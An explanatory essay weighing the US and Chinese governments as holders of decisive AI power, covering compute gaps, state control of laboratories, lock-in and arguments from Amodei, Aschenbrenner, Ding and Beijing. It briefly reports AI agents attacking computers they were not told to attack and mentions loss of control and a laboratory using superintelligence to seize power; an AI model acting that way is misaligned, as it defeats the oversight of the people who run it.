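# Comparing the United States and Chinese governments as holders of decisive AI power

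## What it would mean for one government to lead in AI

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. Companies in both countries train large models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text, code and images and can then write software, do research and operate other programs. Both governments treat a lead in this technology as a matter of national power. This raises the question of whether, and how much, it would matter which of the two governments got so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. Many American politicians and company heads take the answer for granted, but other people, some of them citizens of neither country, do not find it obvious.

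"China" in this question means the party-state, the system in which the Chinese Communist Party directs the government, the courts, the army and the major firms. It does not mean the Chinese people, who have never been able to vote the party out.

### Hegemony and decisive advantage

An AI hegemon is a government whose lead in AI lets it set terms that other states cannot effectively refuse. The terms might concern trade, borders, weapons, or who may build advanced AI at all. A decisive strategic advantage is a larger lead, enough to overcome all combined opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people could take control of the world before anyone caught up. A government could be a hegemon without a decisive strategic advantage. For example, if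 every other country ran its economy on one government's models and chips, each might find it too damaging to refuse alone, even if all of them together could have refused.

Experts dispute whether any lead in AI would be decisive. The argument that it would be depends on advanced models being able to improve their successors. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that if they can, the gap between leaders and followers could grow until followers can never close it. A seven-month lead might then contain what used to be years of progress. Segal adds that superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every field, is not guaranteed, and that nobody can estimate its arrival with much confidence.

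However, knowledge spreads, and once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others try hard to copy it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to decisive power. A state with nuclear missiles on submarines can refuse the demands of a government with much better software, unless that government can disable almost all of the missiles and is confident enough of this to risk its own cities.

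Neither objection is conclusive. A leader can keep its best models secret, and submarines may not stay hidden from a much better equipped adversary. But even people who doubt that a decisive lead will arise may want to know who should hold it if it does.

### The size of the American lead

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, according to an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI is not a neutral party, but Epoch more recently found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company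 Z.ai, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Other measures make the gap look tiny. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026, as The Next Web (2026) reported. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). These percentages are less informative than they seem. The Stanford figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. Arena's zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage of the score means little. By the usual formula, a 39-point difference implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. The Bloomberg figure compares 83.4 with 81.1 on LiveBench, a set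 of test questions, where only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. Score differences this small could still reflect a lag of many months.

The United States leads in the latest rankings. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of the gap arose because the index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, as Tom's Hardware points out.

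Release dates may also understate the lead, because American laboratories often hold their strongest models internally for months, while Chinese ones tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason. The article also presents an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of what the lead would be if Chinese developers could not learn from American models. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, that alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a stronger one, then reduces the lead by about six and a half months, though the evidence for this reduction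 is scarce. If it is roughly right, copying removes about half of the lead that America's computing power would otherwise give it, and whether this continues depends on how well American companies guard their models.

Washington is trying to stop both the copying and the renting. Its export controls limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, but they had left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences for large amounts of such computing. People familiar with Moonshot's plans expect the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses access to that computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

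How far ahead America is in computing power depends on what one counts:

- **All data centres, by electrical capacity:** 56 gigawatts in the United States and 24 in China, in figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that appear in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). Chinese builders have another 50 or so under construction or announced.
- **AI computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026:** about 72% to the United States and under 10% to China, in Epoch AI's estimate, which Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* sets out by year. The American share was 60 to 63% a year up to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026.
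- **The leading laboratories alone:** the 16 to 1 already mentioned.

The figures differ mainly because a data centre full of weak chips has much less computing power than one full of strong chips. China received 18% of the world's AI chips over the period Epoch studied, but less than 10% of their computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world (Cottier 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

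A Chinese hegemon is therefore the more hypothetical of the two at present, but it is not far-fetched. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in The Freedom Frequency, points out that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, and that it would have almost every other advantage if it solved its chip shortage. He thinks Chinese chips are at least a decade from approaching the best American ones.

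### How a company's model could come under a government's control

Companies, not governments, built these systems. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, by Segal's figures, while the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Saying that the American or Chinese government leads in AI therefore assumes that it can take control of what companies have made.

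The Chinese government needs to do little to gain control of the country's AI companies. Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command. It sets long-term strategy and steers private firms towards it, and a policy of "military-civil fusion" speeds useful technology to the armed forces. A 2017 law obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and the party has committees inside large private companies. In 2020 Jack Ma, who built the internet company Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators, and they soon halted the stock-market listing of his payments company. Wang writes that the heads of China's AI laboratories can never forget that the state could do the same to them.

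Most Chinese AI companies, however, publish their best systems as open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run or alter them, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains. No government can monopolise a model that is already on other people's computers. To gain unmatched power, the party-state would have to withhold its strongest models. Some Chinese models are already closed. Alibaba, for example, offers the larger Qwen 4 only through its own servers.

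An American president has several ways to influence AI companies, each with more legal obstacles. The ordinary one is contracts, which make the government a large customer. Anthropic's Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran when the company and the Pentagon clashed, in late 2025 and early 2026, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Segal calls an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. Government pressure can also affect product releases. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was debating how best to release two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national-security concerns.

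Besides contracts, the US government can use emergency powers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first, though it is debatable whether this could force a company to hand over a model. Nationalisation would probably need an act of Congress. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him return them because no statute had authorised the seizure.

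The state may also never catch up with AI laboratories. Segal warns that a laboratory that achieved superintelligence could use it to seize power, in which case the "American" lead would belong to a company rather than the government.

### What "China wins" can mean

People who fear that China will win the AI race may fear conquest, influence, or a regime that nobody can remove. Assessing each fear requires different evidence, and only conquest clearly depends on a large lead.

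Conquest would mean that Beijing used its AI to defeat or subdue other states, perhaps including the United States. That would require something close to a decisive strategic advantage and a government that wants to use it for conquest.

Influence builds more slowly, as countries come to rely on Chinese models, money and technical standards and adjust their behaviour to suit. In comments to Bloomberg relayed in ПРАЙМ's *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026), Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security argues that America might keep the best technology and still lose influence over much of the world this way. Chinese companies offer cheap and accessible models across the developing world, and research suggests that the censorship in them can persist even when customers run them on their own machines.

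The remaining fear concerns China itself. Autocrats need police, soldiers and clerks to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. If AI could do their work, a ruling party might become so secure that no uprising, internal split or reform could dislodge it, even in later generations. This is called lock-in. The party-state could achieve it at home without leading in AI, as long as its systems were good enough to do this work. If China were seven months behind the United States, it would have such systems seven months later. An American lead would not prevent this unless Washington used it to interfere inside China, which would begin to resemble the conquest scenario with the roles reversed.

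### The state and the people now running it

"The United States" can mean a constitutional system, with its courts, states, Congress and regular elections, or it can mean the administration in office. Much disagreement about American leadership comes from people using different meanings. In the online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one contributor treats Donald Trump as an accident of a bad voting system, and so as weak evidence about the country. Another suspects deeper cultural causes, given how many people voted for him.

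Whether the system of government or the people running it matter more depends on timing. Anthropic, in a paper on American leadership, expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, and Trump's term runs to January 2029. The power would then fall to people already in office, and the constitution would matter to the extent that it still bound them. The worry is democratic backsliding, in which an elected government weakens elections, courts, the press or the legislature. In China, the party is an institution with rules and a long history, but under personalist rule, where power rests with one leader rather than a party, army or constitution, the character of the system matters less than that of Xi Jinping and whoever follows him.

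### The choice in practice, and four questions of trust

Hardly anyone gets to choose between an American and a Chinese hegemon. A contributor to the same discussion suggests that the choice is more accurately between China following America to advanced AI in six to twelve months and following in three to six. Measurements of the gap support this. 80,000 Hours says people should expect whatever worries them about the most powerful American AI today to come from China about six months later. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, concludes that "every month counts".

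Preferring one government to the other may justify a policy, but this depends on how much the policy changes the odds. Suppose someone thinks a Chinese hegemon would be far worse than an American one, and a proposed policy lowers the chance of a Chinese hegemon by two percentage points. The benefit is then a fiftieth of the difference between the two outcomes. It has to outweigh any harm the policy does, including any increase in the risk of loss of control, in which advanced AI acts against the wishes of the people and governments that run it. Loss of control would be a disaster whichever government led, so a small rise in its probability can cancel the policy's benefit even for someone who strongly prefers one government.

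How large that preference should be depends on how far one could trust each government with such power, and that trust involves four separate questions.

1. **What does the government want**, for its own citizens and for everyone else?
2. **What limits it**, whether courts, voters, rival states or officials who refuse an order?
3. **How careful is it** with systems that might escape its control?
4. **Can its mistakes be undone?**

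A government may do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Kind rulers whom nothing restrains may not stay kind, and a government under strict legal limits can still rush a dangerous system into use. The last question also affects how much the others matter, because bad aims or carelessness do far more harm when no successor can reverse the result. One contributor to the online discussion bases much of the case for America on this point, arguing that elections give the country a couple of chances to change direction before any long-term order sets in, while China might have none. This argument depends on those elections continuing to work while the technology arrives.

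## The case for American leadership

People who want the United States to lead in AI do not all believe that Americans have better values than Chinese people, or that their government usually behaves well. The best version of their argument needs neither claim. It goes like this:

1. Repression has always needed human enforcers, who can refuse. AI may remove that need.
2. The party-state already has the apparatus of repression, and nobody inside China can lawfully stop it from adding AI.
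3. Americans can discover and correct their government's mistakes through elections, courts, a free press and public whistleblowing.
4. An open society is likelier than a closed one to keep improving its moral ideas.
5. So if one government is going to have unmatched power, it had better be the American one.

Most people who accept the conclusion lean on one or two of these premises and say little about the rest.

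### Repression without enforcers

People who object to a dictator's orders can refuse them, leak the plan or do the job badly on purpose. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped shooting at protesters and joined them, and Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power the same day. This check often fails. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, and the Chinese Communist Party imprisoned him and found other generals. Still, rulers who order atrocities have never been sure how many people will carry them out.

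Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could end that uncertainty. He raised the possibility in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and discussed it at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Four uses of AI worry him most. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read all electronic communication and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. An AI companion that knew someone for years could mould that person's opinions. And an AI strategist, a "virtual Bismarck", could advise the ruler on how to use the other three.

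Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that robot soldiers and police could obey a single leader perfectly, so the leader would not need to fear a coup or a popular revolt. He thinks a dictatorship with superintelligence could be permanent, though no dictatorship has been so far.

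Much of this is still far off. A government with a list of dissidents still needs police to arrest them, and no government has enough robot police for the argument to hold. A ruler would also have to know how to make the machines perfectly obedient. Both Amodei and Aschenbrenner regard control of very capable AI as an unsolved problem, so a dictator who rushed to deploy it might end up with enforcers that no one could control.

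AI also helps a government's opponents. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, points out that activists can use it to organise and that autocrats now find it much harder to hide corruption. Amodei's answer to such hopes is that only comparably powerful AI can defend against powerful AI, and ordinary citizens will not have it. That seems right where the state controls the data centres. It is less clearly right if strong open-weight models remain available, although a government could still run far more copies.

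### Why China in particular

The argument about enforcers applies to every government, since any of them could replace its police with machines. To explain his focus on China, Amodei asks who has the most access to AI, the most political power to start with, and a history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first on his list, ahead of democracies that compete in AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. It governs the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and it has already used AI surveillance against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. He adds that the Chinese people would probably suffer most, and that they have no say in what their government does.

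The first country whose AI can build its own successors could gain a runaway lead, and the danger to everyone else depends on that lead. Amodei wants to make sure that no authoritarian country gets there first. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence, but he does not want the world to depend on that.

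In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not supply factories, energy, engineers or allies, and it is unclear how it would lead to military domination. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became so powerful that none of those things mattered. Amodei could reply that the advantage he fears would grow, but his case would then depend on a runaway lead, which is much harder to establish than a lead of some months.

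Even a very large American lead would not by itself protect people in China. Amodei recognises that the world might divide into blocs, each with its own powerful AI and each almost impossible to overthrow from within. He would have democracies use their greater power to contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and use intelligence services to weaken those autocracies from the inside. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, would have the United States guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs, and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, once it was clear that America would win. In exchange, Beijing would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. His plan probably carries less risk of war, but it could leave more than a billion people under the kind of rule that makes him fear a Chinese victory.

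### Correcting mistakes

Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are. He wants people to be able to try things, compete, notice errors and change course, and he thinks the American system allows this better than the Chinese one.

The end of the bulk collection of American telephone records shows how such correction works. After 2001 the National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' calls in bulk. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists documents about it. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the programme was illegal, and Congress voted the next month to end it. Snowden, the journalists, the judges and the members of Congress did not need the president's permission to act. But Snowden has lived in Russia ever since, out of reach of American prosecutors, and the correction came two years after the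 disclosure and more than a decade after the collection began. If a lead in AI became decisive within months, a correction this slow would come too late.

A more recent example concerns AI itself. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and went public with his concerns about safety. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that such concerns entered the mainstream with Coxon's resignation. Soon afterwards the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported a proposal from Amodei to slow down, and President Trump rejected it. So one employee's warning could reach the president within days, but it did not change the policy.

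The argument about enforcers also weakens the case for American leadership. American soldiers and officials can refuse unlawful orders too, and if machines replace them, a president escapes that check just as a party leader would. Court rulings, too, have effect only if somebody carries them out. Aschenbrenner expects anyone who holds superintelligence to feel a terrible temptation to crush opposition. He hopes that Americans will instead rely on the wisdom of the country's founders, but he does not explain what would make a president do so.

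### What Amodei would forbid at home

Amodei takes this problem more seriously. He says the world needs democracies to fight autocracy, but that they can also turn on their own people, as an immune system can attack the body. AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round the safeguards that keep armies and spies from acting against its own citizens, and he notes that some democracies are already letting those safeguards erode. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

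Amodei considers it entirely illegitimate for a government to use AI for mass surveillance of its own people or for mass propaganda aimed at them. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches, already rules out much domestic surveillance, but he says it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation in public. That used to be pointless because nobody could have listened to it all, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil-liberties laws against this, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

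He thinks democracies may need autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy to defend themselves, so he does not want to ban either. But he fears that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests closer oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. He also wants an international taboo against the worst uses, some of which he thinks should count as crimes against humanity.

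These limits are only proposals, and the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic suggests that the government they would bind has little enthusiasm for them. Yet much of the difference between an American hegemon and a Chinese one depends on whether such limits exist. Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, two former White House officials who want democracies to win, argue in *The Bitter Struggle* (2026) that the hardest conflict is inside the democracies rather than with autocracy, and that democracies will have to trade security against liberty and speed against caution.

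### The argument from moral progress

Someone could discount nearly all the usual complaints about China and still prefer America. Consider a utilitarian who values democracy and human rights only for their effect on welfare. The future may contain trillions of people, perhaps including digital ones. The party's treatment of Tibetans and Uyghurs is a tragedy, but minorities might be a tiny part of that future, if only because the party had assimilated them by force, so their persecution would hardly affect total welfare. Rulers who felt perfectly secure might even allow freer speech. Central planners have never processed information as well as markets do, but a superintelligence might, and it would probably avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward, which starved tens of millions. Life under a Chinese hegemon could therefore be fairly good for most people.

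The utilitarian's objection to Chinese leadership is that it would fall far short of the best possible future. In recent centuries people have extended moral concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations, and on this view most of those changes began in the West. This process is probably unfinished. If there is a moral truth, it probably differs greatly from every current ideology, and a society in which people can argue for unpopular ideas is more likely to find it than one whose official doctrine is Xi Jinping Thought. If there is no moral truth, open argument may still bring most people closer to what they would want on reflection. If the future is very large, the difference in value between a fairly good outcome and an excellent one could outweigh the harm of all of today's repression.

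Taiwan shares much of the mainland's heritage and has become a liberal democracy, which is evidence that the problem is the party's rule and not Chinese culture. Other evidence is weaker. China came last of 24 major countries in a comparison of charitable giving, at 0.03% of GDP against 1.44% in the United States, but the gap is hard to interpret because the two economies and cultures differ so much. Western countries also seem more likely to extend concern to animals, and later perhaps to digital minds, although American factory farms are awful. The same utilitarian expects a Chinese lead to be worse for safety, but cannot tell which country's lead would make war more likely.

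This history is open to challenge. The Chinese philosopher Mozi urged equal concern for everyone more than two thousand years before the European utilitarians, and some of the West's moral advances consisted of giving up practices that Western states had expanded, such as the Atlantic slave trade. The argument also depends on America staying pluralistic after winning. If copies of one or two AI models did most of the country's work and thinking, Americans might hold a narrower range of opinions than they do now. Finally, anyone who cares mainly about people alive this century has no reason to discount the persecution of minorities.

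### How large a lead, and what it would be for

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues for specific American policies by describing two scenarios. In the good one, Washington stops chip smuggling, closes foreign data centres to Chinese laboratories and curbs distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. Democracies use that time to set the rules for advanced AI, and Beijing has more reason to negotiate. In the bad scenario, Washington does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's economy and army adopt them faster than America's adopt American models, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the developing world.

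Anthropic's introduction mentions China overtaking America, but its bad scenario describes a gap of a few months, roughly the same as today's. The company therefore needs to show that near-parity is dangerous, not just that Chinese supremacy would be terrible. Its argument relies on Chinese hacking, rapid military use of new models, and the worry that a close race would make companies and governments on both sides skimp on safety. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it competes with Chinese laboratories for customers.

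Aschenbrenner says a two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure its systems were safe, while a two-month lead would leave no time to stop. Buchanan, who worked on the chip controls as President Biden's adviser on AI, also wants to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he warns that an advantage in computing power provides time, not safety, and that it will disappear unless the United States builds enough energy capacity, enforces its controls and gets its own government to use the technology.

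By September 2026, Amodei thought AI companies should use some of America's lead to slow down, enough to gain perhaps a year or two for safety research without giving up the lead itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly building its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had told them to attack. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds an unresolved tension in the essay, which calls on America both to slow down and to widen its lead through chip controls, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation. The two aims are compatible only if the controls slow China more than caution slows America. The article also cites a model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the country behind may sprint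 while the leader pauses. In the model, a greater fear of catastrophe removes that country's desire to sprint, but taking away its chips does not.

### Moving deadlines and slow diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the newsletter ChinAI, answered Anthropic's paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, complaining that the deadline keeps moving. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 his company was writing about 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says people have told him throughout that time that human-level AI was two years away. This is a good reason to distrust the dates but a weaker reason to think the technology is far off, because a forecast that slips by a year or so can still come true soon afterwards.

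Ding's more important objection is about diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into ordinary use. Anthropic claims a government could field a new AI capability within weeks. Ding has studied more than ten technologies with uses across the economy and finds they took far longer to affect national power. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He also doesn't think China is especially good at adopting new technology. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, even though the country has strong providers such as Alibaba. If AI takes ten years or more to make a difference, export controls look less attractive, because China would have time to build its own chip industry in response.

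Ding also rejects the choice between two scenarios. He argues that China could keep pace in AI without entrenching repression around the world, just as the internet spread without making China, Russia or Iran democratic. The two countries' technologies are less separate than Anthropic suggests. Perplexity, an American company, has offered its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a version of a DeepSeek model retrained to remove censorship.

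A reader who had learned a lot from Ding's book replied that Ding does not take seriously the prospect of AI improving itself very quickly. Ding concedes that this could make AI different from earlier technologies, but he doubts it because of an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. They had to reorganise their work around the AI agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad output. A whole army or economy would have much more reorganising to do. But AI may be able to do some of the reorganising itself, whereas an electric motor could not help a factory owner redesign the factory. Amodei adds that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that new firms can replace old ones that are slow to adopt it.

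How much slow diffusion matters depends on the danger. AI research happens inside a few laboratories, so a lead in models could grow quickly even if most of the economy had barely changed. Ding's history is more reassuring about conquest, which would require factories, drones and trained forces. Repression inside China falls in between, because the cameras and databases already exist and better software could use them fairly soon, but replacing the police and soldiers would take much longer. If that takes twenty years, Americans will vote in five presidential elections in the meantime, and China will probably have a new leader.

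## The case against preferring America

Elections, courts and a free press protect Americans from the US government far better than they protect foreigners. Most people in the world are neither American nor Chinese, and they would care mainly about how the dominant country treated foreigners. Some critics of American leadership think China would treat foreigners no worse than the United States would, and perhaps better. Others trust neither government and think the race between them is more dangerous than a victory by either.

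### Autocratic or aggressive

Amodei admits that the Chinese people would probably suffer most from the party's use of AI. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to him in the left-wing American magazine *Current Affairs*, argues from this that foreigners should worry about a government's aggression abroad rather than its repression at home. It describes the United States as much more aggressive than China, citing examples from the Vietnam War to the recent seizure of Venezuela's president.

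Research on dictatorships gives this distinction some support. The political scientist Jessica Weeks found in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that governments run by a civilian party were no more likely than democracies to start military conflicts, while those run by generals or a single strongman were more likely to do so. So party rule would not by itself make China dangerous to other countries, but Xi's personal dominance of the party might.

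A Chinese victory may more realistically make China's government safe from America than threaten American freedom, as American politicians usually say it would. With a decisive advantage, Washington could overthrow the Chinese Communist Party, and Amodei already wants intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. This would be much harder if Chinese AI kept pace. People who want the party to fall have reason to regret that, but it is not evidence that Beijing wants to overthrow other governments.

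Current Affairs also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, its rival thinks it is preparing to attack, and both end up less safe. Amodei wants democracies to form an "entente", an alliance that gets powerful AI first and uses it to keep autocracies in check. Current Affairs says the name recalls the alliances that turned a local quarrel into the First World War.

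These arguments assume that China's restraint abroad reflects what its leaders want rather than what they can do. China has fought its wars close to its borders, but until recently it could hardly have fought them anywhere else. In 1895 the United States had a tiny army that had barely left its own continent, yet three years later it took the Philippines from Spain.

A patient and ambitious government would also show restraint while it was weak, so China's record is a poor guide to how it would behave as a hegemon. In the 1990s Chinese leaders followed a maxim, often credited to Deng Xiaoping, about hiding their strength and biding their time. But the same suspicion would apply to every weak country, however peaceful, so it doesn't show that China would behave badly. America's record is a better guide, since it includes long periods when no other country could match American power.

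### Foreigners under either hegemon

Henry Kissinger, in *On China* (2011), described American exceptionalism as missionary and Chinese exceptionalism as cultural. In his account, Americans think they have a duty to spread their values, while China does not claim that its institutions suit anyone else. If he was right, a Chinese hegemon might demand favourable trade terms and silence about Taiwan, but would not care how Brazil chose its president. Whether Beijing leaves other countries' politics alone is disputed.

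Even if it does, a hegemon that took no interest in how other governments treated their people would have no reason to stop a massacre. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one American contributor reports that "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals, whereas people in China were usually confused about what other policy a country could have. A country that tries to spread its values may start foolish wars, but it may also use its strength to help foreigners, as Britain did when its navy suppressed the Atlantic slave trade at considerable cost.

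The stronger complaint against America is that its legal limits mostly stop at its borders. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's home abroad from a search by American agents. Amodei would forbid a democracy from conducting mass surveillance of its own people, but in America's case that rule would not cover about 96% of humanity. Sanctions show what this could mean in practice. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed them on judges of the International Criminal Court and on Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert on the Palestinian territories. People under American sanctions can find it hard to keep a bank account. Officials now have to choose each target, but an AI system that read everything could propose thousands of names a day.

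Foreigners get some indirect benefit from American openness. After Snowden leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency was spying on allies as well as on Americans, President Obama promised to stop monitoring the leaders of friendly countries in most circumstances, though he gave ordinary foreigners weaker assurances.

### Who would share the wealth

If AI comes to do most of the work, a government's generosity could matter more to ordinary people than its form. A contributor to the same discussion expects the Chinese Communist Party to share the proceeds more fairly than Washington would, arguing that the gains from fifty years of American productivity growth went mainly to the very rich, while China has kept its capitalists under control. This contributor considers fair distribution at least a hundred times more important than American-style free speech.

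Some evidence supports this view. Xi has campaigned against inequality under the slogan "common prosperity", and the party claims, with some exaggeration, to have ended extreme poverty. Chinese courts have also ruled for workers whose employers replaced them with AI, and the government has publicised the rulings.

But Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism". In a speech that the party's main journal published in October 2021, he warned against a trap in which generous benefits support lazy people. Another contributor to the discussion points out that Beijing has preferred to respond to slumps by subsidising strategic industries rather than giving money to consumers, and that Xi tells the young to "eat bitterness" because hardship builds character. Most elderly people in the countryside get a state pension of only about $30 a month. Xi may object only to the cost, in which case enormous AI wealth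 could change his mind. The same contributor thinks America could change faster, because voters who had lost their jobs would demand it. America might one day pay everybody an income and still call itself capitalist, just as China kept the socialist label when it adopted much of capitalism after Mao.

The argument that China would share more depends on the party remaining generous once it no longer needs its people's labour. Both governments now depend on workers to produce wealth and pay taxes. If machines replaced those workers, Americans would still have their votes, provided that elections kept working. Chinese citizens would have to rely on the party's goodwill and its fear of unrest, and the same machines could reduce that fear.

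People outside both countries would depend on the charity of whichever government held decisive AI power. The United States gave more foreign aid than any other country until the Trump administration closed its aid agency in 2025. Foreigners had no vote on the closure, and it suggests how quickly an American hegemon's generosity could end.

### Beijing's own case

Beijing's official position is that no country should be a hegemon, including China. In 1974 Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations that if China ever became a superpower and bullied others, the people of the world should help the Chinese people overthrow it. In February 2023 the foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which lists complaints about American political, military, economic, technological and cultural dominance. In the section on technology, the ministry accuses Washington of using monopolies and restrictions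 to hold other countries back, citing the treatment of Japan's chipmakers in the 1980s and, more recently, Huawei.

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative followed in October 2023. It states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, and it opposes using AI to interfere in their internal affairs. It also supports a role for the United Nations in governing AI.

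Xi (2026) repeated much of this to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. He called for a "symphony of international cooperation" rather than a solo by one country, and said that unequal access to AI could create a new historical injustice. He also objected to governments that stretch national security to cover AI and put their own security above everyone else's. He did not name the United States, but Fortune (2026) reported the remark alongside the American-led restrictions that have cut China off from some of the most advanced technology.

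China has also created an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The day before the speech, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement, according to MGR Online's *"สี จิ้นผิง" จับมือ 29 ประเทศตั้งองค์กรความร่วมมือ AI โลก* (2026). Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. This is a modest start on correcting a historical injustice, since the course places average fewer than ten a year for each of more than a hundred developing countries.

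In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, specialists took the speech's appeal seriously but doubted its promises. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks countries that cannot afford the best American models may like the offer, although China's earlier attempts to found such bodies had little success. She also thinks the popularity of Chinese open-source models gives Beijing a chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, uses Taiwan to test Xi's respect for cultural diversity. Taiwan is building a language model from its own government data and minority languages to rely less on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

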